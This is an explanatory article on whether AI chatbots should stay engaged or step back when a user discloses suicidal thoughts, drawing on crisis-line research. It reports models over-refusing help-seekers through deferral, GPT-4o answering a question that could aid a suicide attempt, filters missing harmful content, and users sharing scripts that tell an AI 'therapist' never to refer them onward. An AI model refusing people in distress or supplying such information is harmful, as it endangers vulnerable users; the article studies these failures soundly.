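# Should an AI Stay Engaged or Step Back When a User Is in Crisis?

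## The choice an AI faces when a user is in crisis

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot will discuss almost anything, and some of their users write about wanting to die. Companies do not market these products as health care, and regulators do not treat them that way. But the chatbots are free and available at any hour, and many people find them easier to talk to than a relative. Their developers therefore have to decide what the software should do when a user is in crisis.

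A crisis is a state in which distress overwhelms a person's usual ability to cope, often with thoughts of suicide or self-harm. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a study of people who turned to chatbots in crisis, uses much the same definition. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan. These range from a passing thought to a settled intention to act, and a reply that suits one may be badly wrong for the other. A crisis line is a service where trained people answer calls, texts or chats from people in crisis. The main one in the United States is 988, named after its phone number.

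### The possible responses

Suppose a man types this to a chatbot late one night: "I keep thinking my family would be better off without me. I haven't told anyone. I don't know why I'm telling you." He hasn't asked a question or requested anything. The model, or the company that runs it, can do roughly six things.

| Response | Does the conversation go on? | Who has to reach a human? |
|---|---|---|
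| Refuse to discuss it | Only if he tries again | He does, unaided |
| Give a crisis line's number and stop | No | He does, with a number |
| Give the number and keep talking | Yes | He does, with company |
| Help him make contact and stay until it happens | Yes, until a human takes over | He and the chatbot together |
| Alert someone else, such as a parent or a chosen friend | Perhaps | The company does |
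| End the chat | No | He does, unaided |

A cold referral means giving someone a number or link and leaving them to use it alone. In a warm handoff, the first helper stays with the person until the next one has made contact. Suicide-prevention psychologist Ursula Whiteside sketched a warm handoff for chatbots in the Psychiatric Times interview *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (2025). The chatbot would offer to connect the person to 988 and, while they were on the line, keep suggesting steps that might lower their stress.

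*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight language models answer people who disclose suicidal thoughts. It counts a reply as a refusal, of a type it calls "deferral", if the model gives a referral, such as a crisis line's phone number, in place of a real response to what the person wrote. It counts the model as engaged if the referral accompanies such a response. By that standard, the second row of the table is closer to the first than to the third, although a company could truthfully report that its model had provided crisis resources in both the second and the third.

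An AI that stays in the conversation still has to decide what to talk about. One well-established option is to work with the person on a safety plan, a short written list of warning signs, coping steps and people to contact. For the man in the example, it might note that the thoughts come at night, that a shower sometimes eases them, and that his sister answers the phone late at night. The last entry matters most here because it turns the conversation towards someone else.

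Alerting someone is the only option in the table that can happen without the user's agreement. It also depends on systems outside the conversation, because software has to detect the danger and a message has to reach a person who can act on it. Those systems can fail without anyone in the conversation noticing. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* described tests on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account. The testers wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, and no alert arrived.

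### Three decisions that people run together

The example involves at least three decisions, and the answer to one does not determine the answers to the others. People arguing about chatbots and suicide often treat safety as a single scale instead, with refusal at one end.

An AI should not supply information that could help someone end their life. Whiteside counts reducing access to a person's preferred method among the most effective suicide prevention strategies, and wants chatbots to block that access every time. This rule can be hard to apply. Ajmani and colleagues describe an earlier test in which a message mentioned a lost job and then asked a factual question whose answer could help in a suicide attempt. GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model, simply answered it. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI conceded that its filters had let through some content they should have blocked,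 usually because the software rated it as less serious than it was.

The model also has to decide whether to keep talking. The man in the example hasn't asked for anything dangerous, so the rule about information gives no reason to stop. If he had, the model could still decline to answer that question and keep talking to him. Such a request would be a reason to pay closer attention, because it would suggest that he had moved from a thought towards a plan.

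The AI must still decide whether to bring in a human, and how hard to push for it. It could talk warmly for hours without ever suggesting human help, or suggest it in the first sentence and end the conversation. Whiteside would have the chatbot press harder for human contact the more distressed the person is, which requires it to find out whether the person plans to act today or has thoughts that come and go.

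OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists three stated goals for when a user is in crisis: avoiding help with harmful acts, de-escalating the situation and guiding people to real-world support. A flat refusal meets only the first of these goals.

### What withdrawal may confirm

The worry about stepping back draws on the interpersonal theory of suicide, which the psychologist Thomas Joiner proposed in 2005 and Kimberly Van Orden and colleagues set out in full in 2010. The theory traces the desire to die to two states of mind. Thwarted belonging is the sense of having nobody who cares about you and nobody to care for in return. Perceived burdensomeness is the conviction that you are a liability and that your death would be worth more to others than your life. Either can bring on passive thoughts of death. An active desire for suicide arises when a person feels both and has lost hope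 that either will change. The theory treats the capability to act on that desire as separate, which is how it explains why many people think about suicide but never attempt it.

Both states concern how a person believes others regard them. That belief is often wrong, so other people's behaviour can weaken or strengthen it. The man's first sentence is close to a textbook statement of burdensomeness. Suppose the model replies that it cannot help with this and that he should contact a professional. If he already suspected that his troubles were too much for anyone, being turned away even by the one listener he could not tire or frighten would give him more evidence for it.

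The people most exposed to this are plausibly those who turn to chatbots in a crisis. Respondents told Ajmani and colleagues that they had turned to AI because they could not get professional help or feared burdening others. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association similarly observed in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) that many people feel they cannot take their struggles to each other because they believe they are a burden.

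Whiteside describes acute suicidal thinking as a kind of tunnel vision, in which people struggle to solve problems or to remember having got through bad times before. She adds that they do not realise how unlikely they are to feel as strongly in a few days, or even a few hours. A cold referral requires them to find the phone, dial and explain everything again to a stranger when such tasks are hardest. A chatbot that leaves also loses the chance to stay with them for minutes in which the worst might have passed.

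It is uncertain how much of this applies to software. Joiner and Van Orden were writing about relations between people, and a user might take a chatbot's refusal no more personally than a failed web search. The closest evidence comes from callers whom crisis lines have cut off, and those callers were talking to humans. But Whiteside remarks that chatbots can come to feel like real relationships over time, which suggests that the users who have confided most would take a refusal more personally than a failed search.

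### What staying may replace

The opposite worry is that a chatbot may become a substitute confidant, an AI that a person confides in instead of other people. Telling someone brings relief, and the need for that relief pushes people to talk to a friend, a doctor or a parent. If a chatbot provides it every night, the person may never tell anyone else. With nobody else aware of the crisis, no one will notice that they missed work, drive over, or sit with them in a hospital waiting room.

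This argument gets stronger as the chatbot gets better. People go back to their friends when a chatbot is clumsy, but a patient, perceptive one that is always available gives them less reason to have a frightening conversation with someone who might cry, panic or take away their choices. Some users arrange for this deliberately. Whiteside says suicidal people share scripts online for setting up an AI "therapist" and telling it never to refer them to a professional.

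The death of Sophie Rottenberg, reported by NPR, shows why people take the worry seriously. She died by suicide in February 2025, at age 29. For months she had confided her suicidal thoughts to a ChatGPT persona called Harry, and her family found the conversations only later. According to her mother, Laura Reiley, she had not told her parents or her closest friend how distressed she was, and her therapist did not know that she was suicidal. ChatGPT did recommend 988 to her, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted it.

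Reiley believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. She may be right, but people hid suicidal thoughts from their families and therapists long before chatbots existed, and nobody can know whom her daughter would have told without one. It is safer to conclude only that, over months of conversation, her daughter told the chatbot things that might have led other people to help her, and that recommending a crisis line did not get those people involved. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone with intent to die needs a connection to a human trained in assessing suicide risk, and that AI tools do not make that connection.

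The two worries conflict less than they first seem to. Withdrawal does harm because the AI leaves, while staying does harm when nobody else gets involved. A chatbot can address both by staying while it brings in someone else, which is why Whiteside and Ajmani et al. independently use the image of a bridge. The harder case is a user who refuses other help. If the man writes back that he does not want a crisis line number and will not talk to his sister, the chatbot can keep him company on his own terms, press him and risk him ending the conversation, or contact someone without his agreement. Each option has drawbacks, and the bridge image does not help to choose among them.

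### How many people this concerns

The most widely cited figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimated that around 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of all messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent.

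OpenAI's 0.15% amounts to a lot of people because ChatGPT has so many users. Ajmani and colleagues give its weekly users at the time as 800 million, which makes 1.2 million people a week. In August 2026, NPR was still using OpenAI's percentage, with 900 million users, and got 1.35 million. A month later, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users, which would make about 1.8 million if the share has held steady. The share may well have changed, because the percentage is more than a year old and the people who use ChatGPT have changed since.

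The estimate is also uncertain. OpenAI warned that it might change materially as its methods improved, and explained that a detector for something so rare will produce false alarms if it is to catch most of the real cases. To illustrate with invented error rates, if 15 of 10,000 users are truly at risk, a detector that finds all 15 and wrongly flags just 1% of the others will flag about 100 people who are not at risk. Only about one flag in eight is then genuine. These false alarms matter little if a flag prompts the chatbot to ask a gentle question, but a good deal if it prompts a message to the user's mother. The estimate also misses people who only hint that they are at risk, because it relies on explicit indicators.

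None of this shows that ChatGPT makes people suicidal. Suicidal thoughts are common (Ajmani and colleagues cite a figure of 12.8 million American adults who seriously considered suicide in 2023), so many people among a billion users will have them.

The same OpenAI post gives the same estimate, 0.15% of weekly users, for potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI notes that its risk categories overlap but doesn't say by how much. Users who are both in crisis and attached to the chatbot would presumably be hurt most if it abandoned them, and also if they told no one else about the crisis.

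### Why a model needs training for this

Developers teach models to refuse dangerous requests, partly by training them on many examples of such requests. Pleas for help share much of their wording with requests for a suicide method, so a model can learn to refuse based on the wording alone and turn away someone who is asking for help. Goel and colleagues found signs of this in several models, which seem to refuse disclosures of suicidal thoughts through the same internal mechanism as harmful requests.

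A model that engages instead of refusing can still miss the distress, agree that the man's family would be better off without him, or chat pleasantly until he logs off. So developers need examples of both right and wrong responses, and somebody has to judge which are which. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate more than 1,800 ChatGPT responses involving serious mental health situations. The raters agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable.

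## Crisis lines: what happens when contact is kept, passed on or cut off

Crisis lines had to work out how to end contact with a suicidal person long before chatbot developers did. Counsellors sometimes end a call before the caller is ready because other people are waiting, and they pass some callers on to a clinic, a relative or the police. Researchers have listened in on thousands of crisis calls and interviewed hundreds of callers afterwards. Most of the American research covers the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, a network of local call centres that switched to the number 988 in 2022, or the smaller network that came before it.

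### What good contact does

In 2007, the psychologist Brian Mishara and colleagues published the most direct observations. Silent monitors listened to 2,611 calls to 14 centres and rated what the helper did and how the caller's state changed. The researchers analysed outcomes for the 1,431 crisis calls. Callers tended to improve more when the helper showed empathy and respect and worked through the problem with them. Active listening, which includes restating what the caller has said, was not associated with greater improvement. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a 2020 systematic review by Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, also reports that callers hung up less often on helpers who were respectful and made good contact.

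Many of the calls changed little. In Joiner's (2007) summary of the results, only 40% of callers were more hopeful by the end and 49% were less helpless. Monitors rated helpers below minimum standards in 15.6% of calls, and in four calls the helper told the caller to go ahead and kill himself. Comparisons of chatbots with crisis lines should account for how much the quality of human help varies.

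Ratings like these leave cause and effect unclear, since it is easier to be warm to a caller who is already calming down. A trial reported in 2013 by Madelyn Gould, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, and her colleagues avoids this problem. Counsellors at Lifeline centres took a course called Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training at staggered times, and monitors listened to 1,507 calls. The monitors more often judged that callers became less suicidal, less overwhelmed and more hopeful when the counsellor had taken the course. The odds of a caller being rated as less suicidal by the end were 1.74 times as high. Hoffberg and colleagues consider this the most robust evidence about what happens during a call. It suggests that how a counsellor conducts the conversation affects the caller, and that counsellors can learn to do it better.

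Researchers know less about what happens after the caller hangs up. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (Gould, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to eight American centres at the start and end of their calls. Hopelessness, psychological pain and intent to die all fell during the call. The researchers reassessed 380 of them (35%) within three weeks. Their hopelessness and pain had fallen further, but their intent to die had not, and 43% had had suicidal thoughts since the call. The best predictor of these thoughts was how strongly the caller still intended to die when the call ended.

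In a later study conducted during the pandemic, *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) interviewed 437 suicidal callers from 12 centres, on average 13 days after the call. About 88% said the call had stopped them from killing themselves (70% "a lot" and 18% "a little"), and nearly 98% said it had helped. But 41% had had suicidal thoughts again by the time of the interview.

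Callers who felt more connected to the counsellor did better on every outcome, including whether the thoughts came back. The same was true of callers who felt the counsellor had solved problems with them or attended to their safety. About half the callers remembered getting a referral to mental health services, but the referral was not significantly related to any outcome. Counsellors may refer the people with the most serious problems, which could hide a benefit. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that the referral is the part of the conversation that matters.

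The 88% does not measure how many lives the calls saved. Of the 437 callers, 111 said they had been not at all likely to act on their thoughts, but only 44 answered that the question about being stopped did not apply to them. So more than 50 people credited the call with stopping them from doing something they also said they had been not at all likely to do. The study had no comparison group, and it was funded through Vibrant Emotional Health, which runs the line and employed one of the authors.

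The sample also leaves out the calls most relevant to abandonment. Counsellors waited until the end of the call to ask for permission to pass on a caller's details, so anyone who hung up in anger or whose line dropped could not take part. They also did not ask callers who needed emergency services.

The wider literature has similar weaknesses. Hoffberg and colleagues found 33 studies of crisis lines' effectiveness, rated 80% of them at high risk of bias and counted only two randomised trials. A more recent review, *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures for individuals with suicid-related thoughts* (2026), covers nine studies of telephone lines. All nine reported less suicidal distress after the call, though they measured it in very different ways. When RAND published *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California*, no study had shown that such lines lower a community's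 suicide rate, an effect that is hard to test.

### When the contact breaks

Most evidence about failed calls comes from what people write in surveys. *I Called When I Was at My Lowest* (Trail, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) surveyed Australian men, recruited through Facebook advertisements, about mental health during the pandemic. Of 684 men who answered the questions about crisis lines, 100 had used one and 92 of those described the experience. Many praised the counsellor, and a few said the call had interrupted a suicide attempt. Others never reached anyone, including one man who waited on hold for 45 minutes and then had to go back to his children.

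Another man wrote that a line had hung up on him and left him "feeling worthless and more alone than ever". His words come close to the two states in Joiner's theory, perceived burdensomeness and thwarted belonging. A third man recalled that the counsellor interrupted him to say, "I'm not able to continue this call", and asked what he would do when it ended. He told her he would do the dishes or go for a walk. Asking what someone will do next is good practice at the end of a call, but here it came across as a way to get rid of him.

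Trail and colleagues regard the long waits and disconnections as an anomaly. Lifeline Australia, which is separate from the American line, reported an average wait of 70 seconds in 2021 and answered 90% of calls.

Young people in Britain described a milder kind of withdrawal, in which the volunteer stayed in contact but seemed to want the conversation to end. *Young People's Satisfaction With and Perceived Impact of a Multichannel Mental Health Helpline* (Phua, Jan and colleagues, 2026) analysed comments from users of The Mix, a support service for people up to about 25. Its volunteers listen and point people to other services, mostly by email and web chat. One user wished the volunteer had listened "instead of trying to quickly end the chat". Another said they had received little support, "just the links". A third compared the volunteers to a chatbot because they kept using the same phrase.

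The researchers counted 99 mentions of feeling pushed away, unheard, misunderstood or excluded, and 174 of feeling heard. These counts are a poor guide to how common either experience is, because only 5% of the roughly 16,000 people who contacted the service answered the survey, and two of its three open questions asked how the service could improve. The analysis also left out 161 replies saying that no improvement was necessary. It excluded comments that dealt only with referrals to other services, which another researcher was studying, so the count may miss some complaints about links to those services.

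Callers can end the contact too. Some of the Australian men interviewed for *Put your personality into the call* had left a call without the support they wanted because they felt no authentic connection with the counsellor. Once a caller has gone, the counsellor cannot repair the relationship at a later session, as a therapist might.

All of this evidence is self-reported by people who chose to answer. No trial assigns suicidal callers to be cut off, and no ethics board would allow one. A man who felt worthless after a dropped call may have felt much the same before it, and anyone who died afterwards is missing from the survey. Abandonment plausibly does harm, and callers report distress after it, but nobody has measured its effect on suicide. Dropped connections cut some callers off more or less by chance, so researchers could in principle compare those people with callers who got through,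 but most lines do not know who their callers are.

### How a line ends or passes on a call

To end a call well, the counsellor first asks directly about suicide, makes a safety plan with the caller and agrees on the next contact. If the caller needs another service, the counsellor stays on the line until someone there has taken over. Later, the crisis line checks how the caller is doing. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

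Counsellors often don't ask callers about suicide. In Mishara's study, helpers never asked 723 of the 1,431 crisis callers whether they were having suicidal thoughts. Joiner argued that crisis lines undermine their own contribution if staff are reluctant to keep asking. Practice may have improved since. In 241 calls to ten Californian lines monitored in 2014, counsellors at Lifeline network centres asked about current suicidal thoughts in 77% of calls, compared with 52% at other centres. Intent to die at the end of a call predicts later trouble, which is a good reason to ask again before hanging up.

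Asking about suicide can also crowd out the caller's other concerns. One of the men in the Australian survey had called about abuse by a former girlfriend and felt that staff cared only about his suicidal thoughts. *Availability and consumer experience of mental health crisis services in Australia* (Blasic and Lakra, 2025), a review of 11 studies, found the same complaint among many users of crisis lines, who felt that staff put completing a risk screening ahead of their concerns. These complaints aren't a reason to avoid asking, but they suggest that the counsellor should return to what the caller wanted to talk about once the caller has answered.

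Once counsellors have established that a caller doesn't need emergency help, they make a safety plan with the caller. Two-thirds of the callers in the 2025 interviews remembered making a plan for what to do if they became suicidal again. Of these, 73% said the call had done a lot to stop them from killing themselves, compared with 57% of callers without such a plan. Having a plan made no significant difference to whether suicidal thoughts came back, but a safety plan is meant to give people something to do when those thoughts return.

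The counsellor then tries to agree on another contact, which the line is responsible for making. The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline's *Crisis Center Guidance* (2022) suggests telling callers that the counsellor is concerned about them and asking, "Is it OK if we call you back to see how you are doing?" The Lifeline's preliminary rules for 988 told centres to offer this to everyone who had had suicidal thoughts in the past 24 hours. The first follow-up would normally come 24 to 72 hours later. People who agreed would get at least two contacts, and staff would try at least three times to reach anyone who missed one. Counsellors also explain that the calls do not replace treatment and when they will stop.

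#### Do warm handoffs work?

Some callers need a different service straight away. In a warm handoff by phone, the counsellor gets the caller's agreement, rings the other service while the caller stays on the line, and explains the situation so that the caller does not have to repeat it.

Studies of whether warm handoffs get people into care come mostly from primary care, where a doctor introduces a patient to a mental health clinician in person. Their results conflict. *Warm Handoffs and Attendance at Initial Integrated Behavioral Health Appointments* (2018) used the records of adult patients at an urban American hospital that serves many people on low incomes. Patients who had a warm handoff were no more likely to attend their first appointment than other referred patients (odds ratio 0.96, where 1 means no difference).

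Tobin, DePascale and colleagues (2025), in *Brief introductions to increase engagement with integrated psychology services in primary care*, found the opposite among 171 patients. About 80% of those who briefly met a member of the psychology team later attended an appointment, compared with 57% of those who did not. The team member also booked the appointment during the meeting, which may have helped as much as the introduction. Neither study randomised patients. People who had time to stay for an introduction may have been more likely to return anyway, while doctors may reserve warm handoffs for patients they expect not to return.

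In a third study, *Examining the Utility of a Telehealth Warm Handoff in Integrated Primary Care*, people randomly assigned to watch a video of a warm handoff were more likely to expect to accept a referral than people who watched a standard one. The study measured only what people thought they would do.

The disappointing result from 2018 matters most for handoffs to therapy. A patient waits days or weeks between the introduction and the appointment, and in that time can lose heart, lose childcare or find out the cost. A friendly introduction removes none of these obstacles. A transfer to a crisis counsellor takes minutes and requires no later appointment, so it might work better, but we can't tell from the clinic evidence whether it does.

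#### Following up

The evidence for calling people back is stronger, although the best-known figure from crisis lines again relies on self-report. *Follow-up with callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2018) examined 550 callers whom 41 counsellors at six centres had followed up. Of those who gave an interview, 79.6% said the follow-up had stopped them from killing themselves and 90.6% said it had kept them safe. The study did not compare them with callers who received no follow-up, and people who welcome a counsellor's calls are probably more willing to talk to a researcher.

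Emergency departments have produced stronger evidence. The ED-SAFE study, published by Ivan Miller and colleagues in 2017, enrolled 1,376 patients with recent suicidal thoughts or a recent attempt at eight American hospitals. The hospitals first gave their usual care, then began screening all patients for suicide risk, and finally added a second risk assessment, a written safety plan and a series of phone calls over the following year. Within 12 months, 23% of patients in the first phase had attempted suicide, compared with 18% in the last. Screening alone made no significant difference.

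ED-SAFE counted suicide attempts, which is more informative than asking people whether a call helped. But Miller and colleagues compared patients from different periods instead of randomising them, so other changes at the hospitals could explain part of the difference in attempts. The study also cannot separate the effect of the phone calls from that of the safety plan, and too few patients died to show any effect on deaths.

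The Lifeline's guidance cites a randomised trial in five countries, reported in 2008 by Alexandra Fleischmann and colleagues, in which hospital patients who had attempted suicide received nine follow-up contacts over as long as 18 months. Fewer of them died by suicide than of the patients who received usual care. The benefit might be smaller for people who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, because most of them haven't reached a hospital where staff know who they are.

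### Sending help without consent

Sometimes a counsellor believes a caller will die without immediate help, but the caller refuses it. The Lifeline's policy is to seek the caller's cooperation, use the least invasive measure that will keep them alive, and send emergency services against their wishes only as a last resort.

Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016), in *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, studied how often helpers send emergency services without the caller's agreement. Over nine months in 2012, 132 helpers at eight centres filled in a form after each of the 491 calls on which they judged the risk of suicide to be imminent. They sent police or an ambulance without the caller's agreement on 24.6% of these calls, and with it on another 19.1%. On 39.1%, they judged that the danger had fallen enough for emergency services to be unnecessary. The 24.6% figure covers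 only calls judged to involve imminent risk, and the rate among all suicidal callers is much lower.

How well a call goes seems to affect whether helpers act without the caller's consent. They did so on 18% of calls in which they felt the caller was engaged with them, and on 54% of calls in which they felt the caller was not. Part of this gap must reflect danger, because the callers at highest risk were also the hardest to engage. Helpers also rated engagement after the call, and someone who has just sent the police may remember the caller as less cooperative. The decision also seems to depend partly on who answers, since volunteers acted without consent on 43% of their calls and paid staff on 24%.

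The policy favours restraint because involuntary rescue may traumatise or stigmatise people and may deter them from seeking help again. Both reasons are plausible, but Gould and colleagues did not ask the callers or track whether they rang again. The 2025 interviews excluded anyone who needed emergency services, so they don't help either.

The nearest evidence is about how people view the police who respond. In the Australian studies that Blasic and Lakra reviewed, people in crisis described officers as threatening, coercive and at times violent, and said the encounter left them feeling humiliated. They were more positive about mental health crisis teams. Those studies cover police responses in general, including many that no crisis line had requested. Among users of The Mix, one was grateful that the service had got "immediate help from the police", while another did not want it to call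 emergency services and "panic my family".

A caller who expects the police to come may also hide how bad things are. Call records don't show this, because the counsellor hears a milder story and has no reason to act. It would particularly affect people like the man in the example, who is telling someone for the first time and isn't sure why.

### What could carry over to an AI

Much of what good counsellors do is procedure, which software can follow. A chatbot can ask plainly about suicide, ask again before the conversation ends and write a safety plan with the person. It can also offer more than links when someone is in distress. The training trial is encouraging because it tested a teachable way of conducting a conversation. Crisis lines rush people partly because others are waiting, whereas a chatbot has no queue. The man who spent 45 minutes on hold could have talked to a chatbot until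 a counsellor answered.

The evidence is better for working on the problem together than for imitating a counsellor's manner. Mishara and colleagues could not link active listening to better outcomes, and some users of The Mix found it repetitive when volunteers echoed them. Language models are very good at restating what someone has just said, but to work on the problem with someone, a model has to find out what it is, suggest something and change course when the person says the suggestion won't help.

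Other benefits may depend on the listener being human. One user of The Mix took comfort from "knowing these people obviously care". In *Connections on the Line*, a study of a suicide hotline in Hong Kong, a volunteer wondered why people rang if they did not want to hear anything, and concluded that they "called for a human voice". Believing that nobody cares may strengthen the desire to die, and a stranger who gives up an evening to listen is evidence against that belief. A chatbot that talks to everyone at any hour may be much weaker evidence, even if it uses the same words. None of these studies compares human listeners with chatbots. *Identifying Staff Behaviors and Client Outcomes of High-Performing Staff* (2026) found that the best staff on an American line for homeless veterans were more tactful and empathetic. It calls for rigorous comparisons of human and AI agents in call centres.

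Follow-up contact raises the same doubt. A company could easily program a message for two days later, but a counsellor's call may help partly because a person remembered to make it. The company would also have a commercial interest in bringing the user back. Crisis lines set an end date for their follow-up calls, but some people still come to rely on the lines and ring repeatedly.

The most useful crisis-line practice for an AI to adopt may be getting the person to agree to involve someone else who can help keep them safe. Callers agreed to this on 125 of the 491 imminent-risk calls, but it got little attention in the debate over sending the police. For the man in the example, that could be his sister. A chatbot can suggest calling her, help him work out what to say and stay with him while he rings, but it can't ensure that she answers.

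## Frequent callers at Lifeline Australia

Crisis lines expect people to ring once or a few times. A small group rings every day, in some cases for years, and these callers are the nearest human precedent for someone who confides in a chatbot every night. Most of the research on them comes from Lifeline Australia. In 2014 the line answered 735,000 of the 884,000 crisis calls it received, and it expected to answer more if its most frequent callers rang less. Its research foundation therefore asked a team at the University of Melbourne to find out who these callers were and to design a service for them. *Frequent callers to telephone helplines* (Pirkis, Middleton and colleagues, 2016) brings the results together.

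### Who rings, and why

Lifeline's rule of thumb for a frequent caller was 20 calls a month. Pirkis and colleagues converted this to a daily rate of 0.667 calls and applied it to any period longer than a week. The definition therefore covers both someone who rang ten times in one bad fortnight and someone who has rung daily for years.

The team had records of 850,344 calls made between December 2011 and May 2013. They excluded hang-ups, very short calls, calls from blocked numbers and some other categories, which left 411,725 calls from 98,174 people. The 2,594 frequent callers were 3% of those people and made 60% of the calls, an average of about 95 each, compared with fewer than two each for everyone else.

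These figures treat each phone number as one person, which is sometimes wrong. *How to Help Frequent Callers to Suicide Prevention Helplines* (Mishara and Côté, 2024) found that the American line had overcounted its frequent callers because services such as Skype route many people's calls through a single number. But the basic pattern persists in Lifeline Australia's *Frequent Help Seeker Project Alpha Closure Report & Recommendations* (2025), where frequent callers, defined by a threshold of 48 calls in 90 days, make up under 1% of service users and account for 45.5% of total talk time.

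Staff at two Lifeline centres surveyed 317 callers at the end of their calls to learn why people kept ringing. Sixty-nine said they had rung at least 20 times in the past month. In her doctoral thesis, *Frequent Users of Crisis Helplines*, Middleton (2017) compared their reasons with those of callers who had rung 2 to 19 times and those who had rung once.

| Reason for this call | 20 or more calls | 2 to 19 calls | One call |
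|---|---|---|---|
| Regularly rings to talk about feelings | 86% | 63% | 24% |
| Nobody else to talk to | 59% | 75% | 62% |
| In an immediate crisis | 39% | 36% | 34% |
| No hope for the future | 30% | 27% | 30% |

Only the first reason distinguished frequent callers from the rest, and it nearly restates the definition of a frequent caller. Frequent callers were no more likely than one-off callers to have nobody else to talk to, and about as likely to be in crisis. The survey probably understates how many callers were in crisis, because staff did not offer it to those who seemed to be in immediate danger. The results do not support the old complaint that frequent callers are merely lonely and keep people in real trouble waiting.

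Middleton then interviewed 19 of the 69. Pirkis and colleagues sorted these callers into three types. "Addicted" callers rang out of habit and could not resist the urge, support-seeking callers wanted comfort because they could not cope with constant stress, and reactive callers rang when something had upset them. Middleton described these as behaviours rather than fixed types of people, and five of the 19 callers showed two of them.

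One young man first called Lifeline when he began having suicidal thoughts, and then called about once a month. Five years later he was calling three to five times a day. He told Middleton, "I can't get better without calling them".

### Does easy access keep people calling?

Pirkis and colleagues argue that the service reinforces this pattern. A call brings relief, the relief wears off, and nothing discourages the caller from ringing again. Lifeline usually ended calls after about half an hour, but callers did not mind much because they could ring straight back. One man said a call gave him "a little bit of space", after which he might wait two or three hours and phone again.

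Anonymity contributes to frequent calling. The next counsellor knows nothing of the last call, so callers have to tell the whole story again, which many find frustrating. Middleton suggests that for people who ring out of habit, the retelling can turn into rumination and prolong depression or anxiety. Anonymity also let callers look for a better counsellor. If one was rude or silent, they hung up and rang again.

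The same research shows that these callers had serious needs and that most already had professional help. Of the 19 people interviewed, 15 could not work because of illness or disability, and 16 had a regular general practitioner (GP). Pirkis and colleagues also analysed a separate group of patients with depressive symptoms. The 16 who used helplines at least weekly were more likely than the others to see psychiatrists and psychologists and to visit emergency departments, and were less satisfied with their access to health services. A counsellor who ends the call by suggesting a doctor is therefore telling most of these callers to do what they already do. One reason they still ring, according to *Users' Perspectives on Crisis Helplines in Relation to Professional Mental Health Services*, is that some want to be treated as a person rather than a patient.

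People can be in real need and also fall into a habit that does little to meet it, so the two findings are compatible. But the evidence for need is much stronger, because it comes from call records and several surveys, whereas the argument about reinforcement depends mainly on what 19 people said about their own behaviour. Nobody restricted access for some callers and left it open for others to see who fared better.

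More calls can also be a good sign. One woman began calling frequently after a counsellor told her to ring when she noticed the warning signs instead of waiting until she felt suicidal. In the call records, she would look the same as someone becoming dependent.

It is less clear whether frequent calls help the callers. When Mishara and Côté's team assessed 318 calls from 24 randomly chosen frequent callers to the American line, they saw no noticeable change in 63% of the callers and marked improvement in only three. This may be partly because of the quality of the calls. In another sample of 210 calls from frequent callers, counsellors expressed no empathy in 47%. The callers might also have got worse without the line, which Mishara and Côté describe as one of their main ways of coping.

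### Limiting the calls

The simplest response is to cap how often someone can ring or how long each call can last. Pirkis and colleagues found a few studies in which setting limits or assigning callers one particular counsellor reduced the number or length of calls. They also found weaker signs that callers became less suicidal. Most of the studies in their review were small or unrepresentative, and more than two-thirds were from before 2000.

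*Systematic Review of Research and Interventions With Frequent Callers*, by Mishara, Côté and Dargis, covered 27 studies and was more critical. A drop in calls meets the goal of a line that wants fewer calls, but researchers had rarely checked whether the callers' symptoms or suicide risk improved. Lines that limit calls also assume that some other service can help these people more, but many of them already use several services and find them inadequate. The review notes the objection that limits abandon people who need help.

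Professional guidance has since shifted away from such limits. *How to Manage and Support People Who Call/Contact Crisis Support Services Frequently* (2026), a guide from the international crisis-line network LifeLine International, describes punitive denial of service and discretionary limits as ineffective, inappropriate and potentially harmful. It also warns that leaving frequent calling unmanaged can harm the caller. Little outcome research supports either warning. The guide recommends that counsellors talk honestly with callers about how often they ring and explore the reasons with them.

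### One supporter at agreed times

Pirkis and colleagues proposed replacing open access with something closer to a course of counselling. The line would recognise frequent callers by their phone number and offer them a place in the programme. Those who accepted would give up their anonymity and get one specially trained supporter. Together they would agree on goals and times to ring. The supporter would remember earlier conversations, ask how things had gone since, and steer the caller away from repeating the same conversation. The supporter might also write a shared care plan with the caller's GP.

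The calls would then taper off, perhaps from one a day to two or three a week, then to weekly, fortnightly and monthly. Anyone in an acute crisis could ring outside the agreed times but would reach the ordinary line instead of their own supporter. People in danger could therefore still get help, but extra calls wouldn't be rewarded with the person the caller most wants to talk to.

Pirkis and colleagues acknowledged that, under the proposal, a caller could become attached to the supporter and use both services, ending up more dependent than before. They asked for a randomised trial that would count all of each participant's calls. No such trial seems to have followed, and LifeLine International still called the model "proposed" in February 2026. Parts of the model have had weaker tests. Mishara and colleagues describe an Australian programme that gave callers 12 calls from trained helpers.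 Participants were satisfied and some improved, but the programme had no comparison group and only 45% stayed to the end.

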